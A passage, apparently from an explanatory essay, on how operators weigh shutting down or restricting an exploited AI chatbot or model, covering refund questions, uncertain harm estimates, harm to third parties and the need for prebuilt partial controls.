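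In both cases, the company would do better to send every question about refunds to an employee. This might lose $20 a day of the chatbot's benefit but prevent nearly all of the harm.

The formula needs an estimate of *h*, which is very uncertain in the first hours because the operator often doesn't know how many people can use the attack. An operator may also leave out harm to others. X's own losses, for example, didn't include most of what the women in the pictures suffered. When a plausible worst case includes serious injury to other people, it makes more sense to switch the function off and restore it once the facts are clearer.

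Partial restrictions depend on controls that the operator built before the breach. The order against Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but every user lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. An operator that can only turn its whole system on or off will face the same problem.
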